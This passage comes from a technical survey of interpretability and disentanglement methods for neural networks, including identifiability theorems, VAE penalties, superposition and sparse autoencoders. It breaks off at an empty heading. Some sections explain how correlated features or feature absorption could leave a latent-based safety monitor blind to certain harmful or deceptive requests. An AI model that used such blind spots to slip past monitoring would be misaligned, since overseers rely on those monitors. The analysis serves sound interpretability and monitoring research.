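At the lowest loss, the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If we compare two labels y and y′ and take the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, the totals cancel:

(u_y − u_y′)·h(z) = (w*_y − w*_y′)·z

The right side is linear in the factors, so the left side must be linear too, for every pair of labels. The activations must therefore depend linearly on the factors in every direction that U uses. The remainder ν(z) lies in the directions that U doesn't use and can be anything. The labels thus rule out the trick of stretching, rotating and squeezing, but they don't rule out a plain rotation, because rotating the activations and adjusting U to match leaves every prediction unchanged.

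With too few dimensions (m < n′), the best encoder is nonlinear except in special cases, such as when two labels have identical weights. Zhou and Klindt prove this by contradiction. A linear encoder with too few outputs sends some combinations of factors to zero, so changes along those combinations affect the true label probabilities but not the network's predictions. If such an encoder were optimal, all labels would need the same row in U, and the network would give every label the same probability. Even a slight linear dependence on the factors does better than that. In their simulation with n′ = 8 and 64 labels, a nonlinear encoder outperformed a linear one at two, four and six dimensions. At eight and ten dimensions, both predicted the labels almost perfectly.

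Two further theorems recover individual factors. One explains how single neurons could come to match single factors. It requires non-negative factors, exactly as many neurons as factors, non-negative activations, and a preference for low energy, defined as the average sum of squared activations. The within-class variance of the activations is held constant, since otherwise the network could save energy by shrinking everything. A neuron that computes az₁ + bz₂ has the square

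a²z₁² + b²z₂² + 2ab z₁z₂

Because a, b and the factors can't be negative, the last term can only add energy. It disappears when a or b is zero, so at the minimum each neuron responds to one factor. The full theorem also assumes that the label is generated first and that the factors follow an exponential distribution given the label, with the same total entropy for every label.

### Sparse factors and the spark condition

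The fourth theorem covers cases with more factors than dimensions. It assumes that the labels depend on the n factors z only through n′ measurements, A*z, that at most k factors are non-zero at once, and that spark(A*) > 2k. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent.

Suppose a model has three factors and two measurements, where harm has the column (1, 0), violence has (0, 1) and medicine has (1, 1). No two columns lie on the same line, but harm plus violence equals medicine, so the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, is 3. Recovery is unique if the spark is more than twice the number of active factors. If only one factor is active at a time, this condition holds because 3 > 2, and a reading of (2, 2) can only come from medicine at strength 2. If two factors can be active, the same reading could also come from harm and violence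 at strength 2 each, and the measurements can't distinguish the two cases.

The number 2k appears because two solutions with k active factors each can differ in up to 2k places. If two different solutions gave the same measurements, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k columns that equals zero, which the condition forbids. A matrix with n′ rows has a spark of at most n′ + 1, so k can be at most half the number of measurements.

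Zhou and Klindt prove that a trained classifier inherits this property from A*. The part of its activations that U reads then has exactly one explanation in terms of k active factors. Sparse coding can find it by looking for the explanation with the fewest active factors. But this guarantee requires knowing A, the matrix that maps factors to activations, and anyone studying a language model has to estimate A as well as the factors.

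In their simulations, Zhou and Klindt used 16 factors, eight dimensions and between one and three active factors. When they supplied A, sparse coding recovered the factors almost perfectly. An ordinary linear readout explained only about half of the variance, as expected when eight dimensions represent 16 factors. When they estimated A from the activations alone, the MCC was about 0.86 with one active factor and noticeably lower with more.

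Neurons also aligned with factors in simulation, but slowly. With five factors and no penalty on large weights, only three of ten networks reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million training steps. With a moderate penalty, all ten did. The alignment depends heavily on the factors being non-negative. When Zhou and Klindt flipped the sign of each factor's value with a probability of 10%, the MCC fell from 0.994 to 0.770, and at 50% it fell to 0.049. Dependence between the factors seemed to do little harm, since the MCC was 0.968 at a correlation of 0.5, but correlated factors inflate the MCC, which weakens this evidence.

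The test on language models is much less direct, because nobody knows their true factors. Zhou and Klindt reason that if two models have recovered the same factors, a neuron that has isolated one of them should have a counterpart in the other model. They gave GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama the 100,000 most frequent single words from Wikipedia and recorded neurons in the last block of each. For each neuron, they computed an automatic interpretability score and its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. More interpretable neurons tended to have closer matches, though the relationship was weaker than in image models.

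This fits the theory, but other explanations fit as well. A neuron that responds to something common and simple, such as capital letters, could easily be interpretable and present in every model, regardless of whether the other factors are. Single words also leave out most of what matters for safety, since the harm in a request usually depends on how several words combine. The models are small, with at most 1.1 billion parameters.

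### Results for next-token prediction

A language model is also a classifier, with tokens as its labels. It computes a final activation f(x) from the text x, takes the dot product with a vector g(y) for each token y, and applies the softmax. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that if two models give identical probabilities to every next token, an invertible linear map connects their final activations, apart from components that don't affect the predictions. Those components can differ in any way. Under suitable conditions, a linear probe that works in one of the models therefore has an equivalent in the other. Marconato and colleagues assume no underlying factors, so their theorem relates the two models to each other but can't show that either has recovered such factors.

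According to *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), a model's activations can omit coordinates of the past that leave the next-token probabilities unchanged, but not those that change them. If a user's intention never affects the text that follows, training does not push the model to represent it.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, do assume factors. In their model of text, discrete concepts produce both the context and the next token, and the concepts may depend on one another. They show that the final activation is then approximately

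f(x) ≈ A [log p(c|x)] + b

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values c, given the text. The activation thus carries how probable a concept is in light of the text, which is not the same as the concept itself. Someone who asks how to make counterfeit money may be a forger or a novelist, and the question alone may not settle which. The approximation becomes accurate only when the text almost determines the concepts. Liu and colleagues also need any single token to reveal little about them.

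Just thirteen yes-or-no concepts have 8,192 combinations, more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical 7-billion-parameter model, so in general we can't invert A. The experiments avoid this problem by testing concepts one at a time. For each of 27 concepts, Liu and colleagues computed the average difference in activation between word pairs that differ in that concept, and trained a linear classifier. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, each classifier's direction lined up much more closely with the difference for its own concept than with the others. The theory predicts this, but so would a less specific one, because a classifier trained on certain pairs tends to follow their difference, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

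The follow-up *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the combinations with a separate list of log-probabilities for each concept and tries to undo the mixture. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many ways of undoing it fit the activations equally well, which is the rotation problem again in a space with more concepts than dimensions. They add a sparsity assumption to choose among these solutions, but warn that with limited data several sparse ones may still fit, including some that capture only noise.

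### How well language models meet the assumptions

Log-linear labels are the easiest assumption for the network to satisfy, because the softmax is built into the model. But it is doubtful that the data are log-linear in the factors people care about. Suppose a model should refuse a request only if the request has both a violent verb and a human object. The log-odds of refusal might be +4 when both are present and −4 otherwise. No pair of weights on verb and object produces this pattern, because a weight on the verb adds the same amount whatever the object is. We can restore log-linearity by adding "violence against a person" as a separate factor. The theorem then applies to the longer list, but we have chosen the factors to make the equation hold, and they may not be the ones we started with.

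The softmax also gives every token a nonzero probability, but many sequences never occur in real text. Marconato and colleagues point out that in these cases a model with a softmax can't match the true distribution exactly, however large it is.

Real training also stops short of the global optimum, and being close to it does not guarantee similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can make almost identical predictions and still have activations that no linear map connects. A small version of their construction has four tokens, whose vectors have length 10 and point right, up, left and down. Each context has an activation of length 1 that points in the same direction as the vector of its most likely token. That token's score is 10, its neighbours' scores are 0 and the opposite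 token's score is −10, so the model gives the most likely token a probability above 99.99%.

Now suppose we swap the vectors for the "up" and "left" tokens, and swap the activations of their contexts too. Each context still gives its likely token the same probability, and only the tiny probabilities of the other tokens change. The KL divergence between the original and swapped models is less than 0.0005. But the activations for the "right" and "left" contexts, which used to point in opposite directions, are now at right angles. No linear map can make that change. We can make the divergence as small as we like by lengthening the token vectors, which leaves the activations unchanged.

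Nielsen and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between image classifiers that performed about equally well after training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In simulations, wider networks had more similar representations, so the representations of large models may be more alike than in the worst case. The researchers also proved that models must have similar activations if they are close on a stricter measure that includes variation in the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens. The usual training loss gives such tokens little weight.

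Capacity is harder to assess because nobody knows n′ for language. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and activations with around a thousand dimensions or somewhat more, depending on the version. Having more tokens than dimensions makes it easy to satisfy the diversity condition most of these theorems need, that the token vectors span the whole activation space. It also means n′ could be in the tens of thousands, far above m. In that case Zhou and Klindt's negative result applies, and the best encoder is nonlinear in the factors. Linear probes work well for many concepts, which suggests that the distortion is often mild, but a successful probe for one concept does not show that the whole set of factors is linear. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap is whether real data have a true set of sparse factors at all.

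### Axes without names

Even when all the assumptions hold, a method can return a latent equal to −2 times a true factor. This counts as perfect recovery under the theorem of Joshi and colleagues, which allows a negative scale. High values of the latent may therefore belong to harmless requests, and its position in the code carries no information because the order is arbitrary. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that, under an assumed hierarchy, each discrete concept in text can be identified up to a relabelling of its states. A concept with the states "harmful" and "harmless" would be recovered as two states with nothing to indicate which is which.

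The mathematics applies equally to factors that mean nothing to people. Marconato and colleagues observe that the difference between the vectors for the strings "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the difference for another pair of random strings. A recovered factor could be a pattern common to certain websites, or a blend of topic and tone with no English name. To justify calling a latent "harm", someone has to compare its values with human judgments of actual requests, and identifiability theorems don't help with that comparison.

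## Training a model to keep its factors independent

Unlabelled inputs alone cannot determine the factors behind them, yet some autoencoders trained only on unlabelled images have given each factor its own latent. From 2017 onwards, researchers proposed several training objectives meant to produce this result reliably. All modify the variational autoencoder (VAE), and most reward codes whose latents are statistically independent.

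### The loss of a variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder turns each input into a single code, while a VAE turns it into a range of possible codes. For each latent j, the encoder computes a mean μⱼ(x) and a variance σⱼ²(x). The VAE then draws a value from the Gaussian with that mean and variance and passes it to the decoder. In effect, it adds noise to every latent, and the encoder sets the amount. Training minimises

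loss = −E[log p(x|c)] + KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c))

The reconstruction term, −E[log p(x|c)], is low when the decoder gives the original input a high probability in spite of the noise. The divergence term compares q(c|x), the range of codes for one input, with a fixed distribution p(c), the prior, in which all latents are independent standard Gaussians. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. With a Gaussian for each latent, it equals

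½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

A latent with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input has a divergence of 0 and carries no information. If a latent has mean 1 and variance 0.1 for some input, its divergence is ½(1 + 0.1 + 2.30 − 1) = 1.20. Reducing the variance to 0.01 raises the divergence to 2.31. Training therefore reduces a latent's variance only if doing so lowers the reconstruction term by more than it raises the divergence.

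The β-VAE, introduced in 2017, multiplies the divergence term by β, which is greater than 1. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, note that its inventors used values from 4 to 250, depending on the dataset. A higher β increases the penalty on all information in the code, so weak factors can disappear from it. In the simplest case, the decoder is linear with a noise variance of 1, and the factors change the input in perpendicular directions. A latent then represents a factor only if that factor contributes more than β to the variance of the input. If head angle contributes 9 and lighting contributes 3, an ordinary VAE (β = 1) represents both, but a β-VAE with β = 4 drops the lighting.

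Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, show a β-VAE that lost a factor in this way. Trained on pictures of simple shapes, it encoded their size and horizontal and vertical position but not their orientation. It still scored 100% on a disentanglement test common at the time, because the test's classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination.

### Splitting the divergence term

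Chen and colleagues showed that the divergence term has three parts. Let q(c) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. We can then write the ratio inside the divergence as a product:

q(c|x)/p(c) = [q(c|x)/q(c)] × [q(c)/∏ⱼ q(cⱼ)] × [∏ⱼ q(cⱼ)/p(cⱼ)]

Taking logarithms and averaging over the data gives

average divergence = I(x; c) + KL(q(c) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(cⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(cⱼ) ‖ p(cⱼ))

I(x; c) is the mutual information between input and code, and the middle term is the total correlation. The final sum measures how far each latent, taken on its own, is from a standard Gaussian. For two Gaussian latents with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.14 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 when ρ = 0.9.

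The β-VAE puts the same extra weight on all three parts. Kim and Mnih argue that the extra penalty on mutual information may be unnecessary for disentangling and can make reconstruction worse. Their FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues add weight only to the total correlation.

Computing the total correlation exactly at each training step would take too long because q(c) depends on every input in the dataset. FactorVAE estimates it with a second network. It shuffles the values of each latent separately across a batch of codes, which destroys any dependence between latents. The second network learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, and its estimated odds that a code is real are used to estimate the total correlation. The β-TCVAE estimates the total correlation from each batch with a weighted, slightly biased formula, so it doesn't need a second network.

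Kumar and colleagues instead penalise covariances between latents, in two versions of DIP-VAE. The covariance matrix of the sampled codes is the average covariance of the noise plus the covariance of the means μ(x). The noise is independent between latents, so any covariance between two latents comes from the means. DIP-VAE-I pushes the covariance matrix of the means towards the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and DIP-VAE-II does the same for the sampled codes. Kumar and colleagues recommend version II when there are more latents than factors, because version I keeps every latent active and can then split one factor over several latents.

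| Method | Change to the VAE's loss | Parts of the divergence it targets |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Multiplies the divergence by β | All three |
| AnnealedVAE | Keeps the divergence near a target that rises during training | All three |
| FactorVAE | Adds a penalty on total correlation, estimated by a second network | Total correlation |
| β-TCVAE | Puts a weight β on total correlation, estimated from the batch | Total correlation |
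| DIP-VAE-I | Pushes the covariance of the means towards the identity | Total correlation, through the covariances of the means |
| DIP-VAE-II | Pushes the covariance of the sampled codes towards the identity | Total correlation and the per-latent part, through variances and covariances |

Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. If c₁ is a standard Gaussian and c₂ = (c₁² − 1)/√2, both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, although c₁ determines c₂. Even full independence does not guarantee disentanglement, because a code of pure noise also has independent dimensions. Kim and Mnih therefore call a low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement.

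### Why latents line up with factors

None of these penalties explains why a latent would match a factor. Independent standard Gaussians have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so neither the prior nor the total correlation favours particular axes. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) adds a comparison with normalizing flows, reversible networks that turn inputs into codes. Their training includes the same total correlation penalty, but they do not generally produce disentangled codes.

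Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, attribute the alignment to the encoder's noise. The encoder gives each latent its own variance but no covariances, so the noise's covariance matrix is diagonal. Designers probably chose this form because it is easy to compute, but it gives some rotations of the code a lower loss than others.

Their example has two latents and a decoder that outputs three numbers: 4c₁ + c₂, −3c₁ + c₂ and 5c₁ − c₂. Let s₁ and s₂ be the noise variances. The noise then adds an average squared error of

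(4² + 3² + 5²)s₁ + (1² + 1² + 1²)s₂ = 50s₁ + 3s₂

For small variances, the divergence term depends on them mainly through −log s₁ − log s₂, so fixing the divergence fixes their product, P = s₁s₂. The error is lowest when the less important latent is noisier, and the minimum error is 2√(50 × 3 × P) = 24.5√P.

If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to undo the rotation, the noise-free output stays the same, but both latents now have a large effect on it. The error becomes 30.5s₁ + 22.5s₂, and its minimum is 52.4√P, more than twice the minimum for the original axes. The best rotation gives a minimum of 23.2√P, slightly lower than the original axes do, and at that rotation the two latents change the output in exactly perpendicular directions.

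Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, finds these same perpendicular directions. For a nonlinear decoder, Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version, based on how the decoder responds to small changes in the code. The proof is somewhat indirect because it considers the noise error separately and under a simplified loss. For linear VAEs, *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) shows that a diagonal noise matrix makes the best decoder unique up to the order and signs of the latents. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) also obtains the PCA directions in a linear model.

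To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder use a full covariance matrix, which restores the rotational symmetry. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes with known size, orientation and position, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. Scores varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the normal β-VAE, but the same drop appeared on two synthetic datasets.

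The alignment is useful only if the real factors change the input in perpendicular directions and by different amounts. If two factors have equally large effects on a linear decoder's output, every rotation of their latents gives the same training loss. If their effects are not perpendicular, the axes with the lowest loss mix the two factors. Small sets of artificial images may meet these conditions, but there is no general reason to expect harm and violent vocabulary to meet them.

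### The 12,000-model study

Kim and Mnih, Kumar and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all reported that their methods improved on the β-VAE, and Chen and colleagues found that their β-TCVAE also matched FactorVAE. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues compared the six methods in the table under equal conditions. They used six penalty strengths for each method, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds per setting, which makes 12,600 combinations. A seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. They gave all models ten latents and the same architecture and optimiser, and evaluated them with six disentanglement scores.

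The method mattered less than the other choices, explaining 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. A run with a lucky seed and a poor penalty strength often beat one with an unlucky seed and a good penalty strength, and no method was consistently best. All six methods used diagonal noise, so the mechanism described by Rolínek and colleagues was present in every run, which may partly explain why the choice of penalty made so little difference.

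A method that only sometimes works could still be useful if researchers could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues examined measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and total correlation, but found no clear relationship with disentanglement. They also chose the best settings on one dataset with one score and compared models trained with those settings against randomly selected models. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when both the dataset and the score changed. Even with good settings, a practitioner would not know which seed had worked.

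The penalties reduced dependence between the sampled latents. But researchers usually use the means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more dependent as the penalty grew stronger. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means directly. Sampling noise can account for the difference. Suppose two means each have variance 0.1 and their correlation is 0.9. If we add independent noise with variance 0.9 to each, the sampled latents have a correlation of only 0.09. A penalty on the samples can therefore be low while the means are strongly correlated.

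In theory, disentangled codes should make new tasks learnable from fewer examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the factors from each code, then divided their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is weak evidence against the theory because few of the models were well disentangled. The study also did not test other possible benefits, such as interpretability. Its longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, covers more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reaches the same conclusions.

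### Correlated factors

In these datasets, every factor varied independently of the others, as independence penalties assume. In requests to a model, however, harm is correlated with particular topics, tones and words. If two factors have a correlation of 0.9, a code with one accurate Gaussian latent for each has a total correlation of 0.83, so the penalty discourages an accurate code.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove a more general version of this. Suppose a VAE has an independent prior, the real factors are correlated, and a smooth, reversible function connects the factors to the latents. The VAE can then match the data distribution exactly only if its latents are entangled. Their example is foot length and body height. A model with a separate, independent latent for each would generate tall people with tiny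 feet more often than they appear in real data.

We can work out what an independent code might look like for harm (h) and violent vocabulary (v). Suppose both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum has variance 3.8 and their difference has variance 0.2, so two independent latents with variance 1 are

c₁ = (h + v)/1.95 and c₂ = (h − v)/0.45

If "how to kill the lights in my room?" has h = −1 and v = 1, its c₁ is 0, the same as for the counterfeiting question, which has h = 1 and v = −1. A monitor that reads c₁ would do well on typical requests, where harm and vocabulary agree, but could not distinguish these two. Harm can still be recovered from the code, since 1.95c₁ + 0.45c₂ equals 2h, but no single latent represents it.

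Träuble and colleagues found this pattern in trained models. They introduced correlations between pairs of factors in image datasets and trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. In their main example, object size was strongly correlated with viewing angle. In the best of the 180 models trained on these images, one latent encoded the direction in which size and angle increased together, and another encoded the small deviations from it.

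Across those 180 models, the average entanglement score for size and angle was 0.38, compared with 0.08 when the factors were uncorrelated. The average for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was smaller on two other datasets, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. The usual scores average over all factors, so a single entangled pair can go unnoticed, and that pair could be the only one that matters for a safety monitor.

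The entangled models still distinguished the two factors. The model from the main example could reconstruct large objects at small viewing angles, a combination that never occurred in training, and its codes for them extended the pattern of the training codes. Träuble and colleagues could therefore separate the factors after training with a linear regression on only 100 labelled images, which reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The correction sometimes failed for factors without a natural order, such as colour, or when the correlated factors were not confined to two latents.

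Training β-VAEs on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked even better, and often produced a perfect disentanglement score despite strong correlations. The pairs were not labeled with the factor that had changed, and the factors were still correlated across them. If size changed while the viewing angle stayed the same, the new size was still a likely one for that angle, so the change was usually small. For harm, minimal pairs like those of Wu and Wei would serve the same purpose.

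Another response is to change the definition of independence. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that penalising the mutual information between subspaces fails for correlated factors even when every training example has full labels, and proposes conditional independence instead. For example, among requests with the same level of harm, the harm subspace should carry no information about the vocabulary subspace. The two may still be correlated over the whole dataset, so the penalty no longer discourages an accurate code.

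The correlations may also involve groups that nobody has labelled. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) presents a method that searches for such groups during training and requires independence only within them. In the paper's comparison, methods that ignored the hidden groups produced subspaces that shared little information but also lost information about the factors. The new method kept the most information about the factors, and its subspaces still shared relatively little.

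### Recent work and language models

Researchers still use and extend the older VAE objectives. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) splits the total correlation into further parts, and *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (2026) minimises the total correlation with a different estimator. *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) applies the β-TCVAE to simulations of fluid flow. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) uses VAEs of this family as baselines and trains each model 20 times, which is sensible because results depend heavily on the seed.

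*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) applies a related objective to vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. The model has one latent vector for the task and another for the domain, the setting in which the task takes place. Training brings the vectors of matched examples together and pushes the distribution of the combined vector towards a Gaussian with independent coordinates. The paper describes this as approximate disentanglement, with no guarantee of independence. The Gaussian is the same in every direction, so the matched examples have to determine which vector holds the task.

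None of these studies adds an independence penalty to the training of a large language model. Such a penalty would be hard to apply, because a language model has thousands of dimensions per layer, while Kim and Mnih tested their estimator on codes of about ten latents. An ordinary language model also lacks the encoder noise that aligns a VAE's latents with axes. And the factors in text are correlated, so a simple independence penalty could worsen the separation of harm from vocabulary.

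Researchers have instead looked for independent components in language models that are already trained. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies linear ICA to their activations, which takes much less compute than training a sparse autoencoder for every layer. Standard ICA often failed to converge, partly because a few tokens have extremely large activations. A modified procedure gave acceptable results on five times as many layers of GPT-2 Small. ICA can reveal useful directions, but it assumes that factors are independent, so it may mix harm with whatever usually accompanies it.

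*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty to sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's activations, so that the directions of different latents become closer to perpendicular. For each of 2,000 latents, a language model wrote a description from 20 text snippets, then tried to pick which of five snippets matched it. It did significantly better than the 20% expected from guessing, but the strength of the penalty made no significant difference. The penalty also doesn't prevent latents from being correlated, because two latents with perpendicular directions can still be active on exactly the same requests.

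## Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders in language models

Researchers who look for separate factors in trained language models mostly assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. The activation is then approximately a sum of these directions:

h ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, and zᵢ measures how strongly the concept is present. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a model that adds the directions for "muddy footprint" and "broken window" and uses the result to predict the word "burglary". They assume zᵢ is never negative, because the opposite of a concept's direction would often mean something quite different.

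The hypothesis describes how the whole activation is put together, which is a stronger claim than that linear probes work, since a probe only needs a direction that separates two classes. A model trained on transcripts of the game Othello seemed to be an exception but turned out to fit the hypothesis. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers first used nonlinear probes to read the board from the model, and that Neel Nanda later found linear directions for the board and could edit the model's board state with them.

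Other exceptions seem harder to resolve. Joshua Engels and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some concepts need several dimensions at once, such as the day of the week, which fits on a circle but not on a line. A circle in a plane is consistent with the hypothesis if each concept can have a subspace. But most tools for finding concepts look for single directions, and many different sets of directions can cover a circle. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, suggest that two training runs may find different sets.

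### Three features in two dimensions

If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use directions that overlap somewhat, which lets them represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

For example, suppose a model represents harm, violence and medicine in two dimensions, as three arrows of length one spaced 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two arrows is −0.5. We read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's arrow and replacing negative results with zero.

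| Strengths of harm, violence and medicine | Dot products | After removing negative values |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is read correctly because its interference with the other two is negative and disappears. When harm and violence are both active, each reduces the other's reading to 0.5. The third row comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. All three features are active in that row, but two vanish from the readings, and all three would vanish if their strengths were equal.

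When harm and violence are both at strength 1, the activation is still enough to recover their strengths, provided we know that at most two features are active and none is negative. Under those conditions, no other strengths produce the same point. We could find the strengths by searching through the combinations, but not by reading one direction at a time. The three arrows add up to zero, so no linear reading can give 1 for harm and 0 for both of the others. When all three features are active, the activation no longer determines their strengths. For example, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

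### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions without labels. For an activation h, it computes the code c and the approximation ĥ as follows:

c = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec c + b_dec

In the standard version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero as we did in the table. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so ĥ is a sum of directions weighted by the code, plus a constant. Training minimises

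loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σⱼ |cⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases in proportion to the value of each active latent, and α sets its weight. Researchers fix the length of each column of W_dec at one. Otherwise, training could make the penalty negligible by making the latent values tiny and the columns huge.

The L1 penalty also makes the active latents too small. If a latent with activation c has exactly the right direction for a feature of strength z, the loss is (z − c)² + αc, which is lowest at c = z − α/2. Several newer designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token, while BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch of tokens. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero.

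Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few of a very large number of factors are active on any token, whereas the independence penalties of the previous section assume that factors vary separately. The sparsity assumption is plausible for language. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare in text, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

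Sparsity does not solve the problem of correlated factors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every harmful request in the training text used violent words, one latent for the combination would reconstruct the activations as well as two would, with a lower sparsity penalty. The same problem can arise when the correlation is far from perfect, if one feature always occurs with another that sometimes occurs alone.

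### Splitting and absorption

A small sparse autoencoder may have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one may have separate latents for algebra and geometry and none for mathematics in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. An algebra latent can contain the general mathematics direction as well as whatever is specific to algebra, so it reconstructs the activation more accurately than the general latent, without a second latent being active. If many concepts split this way, we would expect the low completeness that Mueller and colleagues measured in sparse autoencoders.

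Chanin and colleagues studied splitting with the task of identifying a token's first letter, where they knew the right answer for every token. They used Google DeepMind's autoencoders for its model Gemma 2 2B. In one with about 16,000 latents, the letter L had two latents, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. To detect such cases, they trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, at most 1) by more than 0.03, they counted a split. Splits were more common in autoencoders with fewer active latents per token.

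They don't consider a split of this kind a serious problem in itself, because both halves are easy to recognise. They are more worried about a related failure they named absorption, in which a general latent is not active on some of the cases it seems to cover. For example, another of these autoencoders has a latent that is active on most tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. Although the model can spell "short", this latent is not active on it, and a different latent that responds to "short" and "SHORT" is active instead.

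The second latent carried the missing information. Its direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues found that setting it to zero reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After they removed only the part of it that pointed along "starts with S", setting it to zero had no significant effect.

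The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length one, and the specific one ("short") never occurs without the general one ("starts with S"). With a latent for each, the word "short" activates both at strength 1, and the L1 penalty is 2α. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to 1.41α. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the single latent gives the lower loss. In a TopK autoencoder, it also leaves room for one more latent to be active.

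Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial model of four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made the second feature occur only when the first did. The latent for the first feature kept the right direction in the decoder, but its encoder no longer responded when the second feature was present. The latent for the second feature took on the sum of both directions. Every feature was linear and sparse, so linearity and sparsity do not guarantee recovery.

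Absorption occurred in all of the several hundred autoencoders tested, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, since it only counts cases where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later token. No setting removed the problem. Autoencoders with few active latents missed many cases, while those with many active latents produced more false positives. None did as well as a logistic regression probe.

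Absorption would be hard to notice in a safety monitor. A latent for harmful requests might not activate on counterfeiting requests because a counterfeiting latent already includes the harm direction. Anyone who checked the general latent's label against the requests that activate it most would find only harmful ones and miss the gap. Chanin and colleagues give deceptive behaviour as an example of something a latent would need to track without such gaps.

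### Different latents from different seeds

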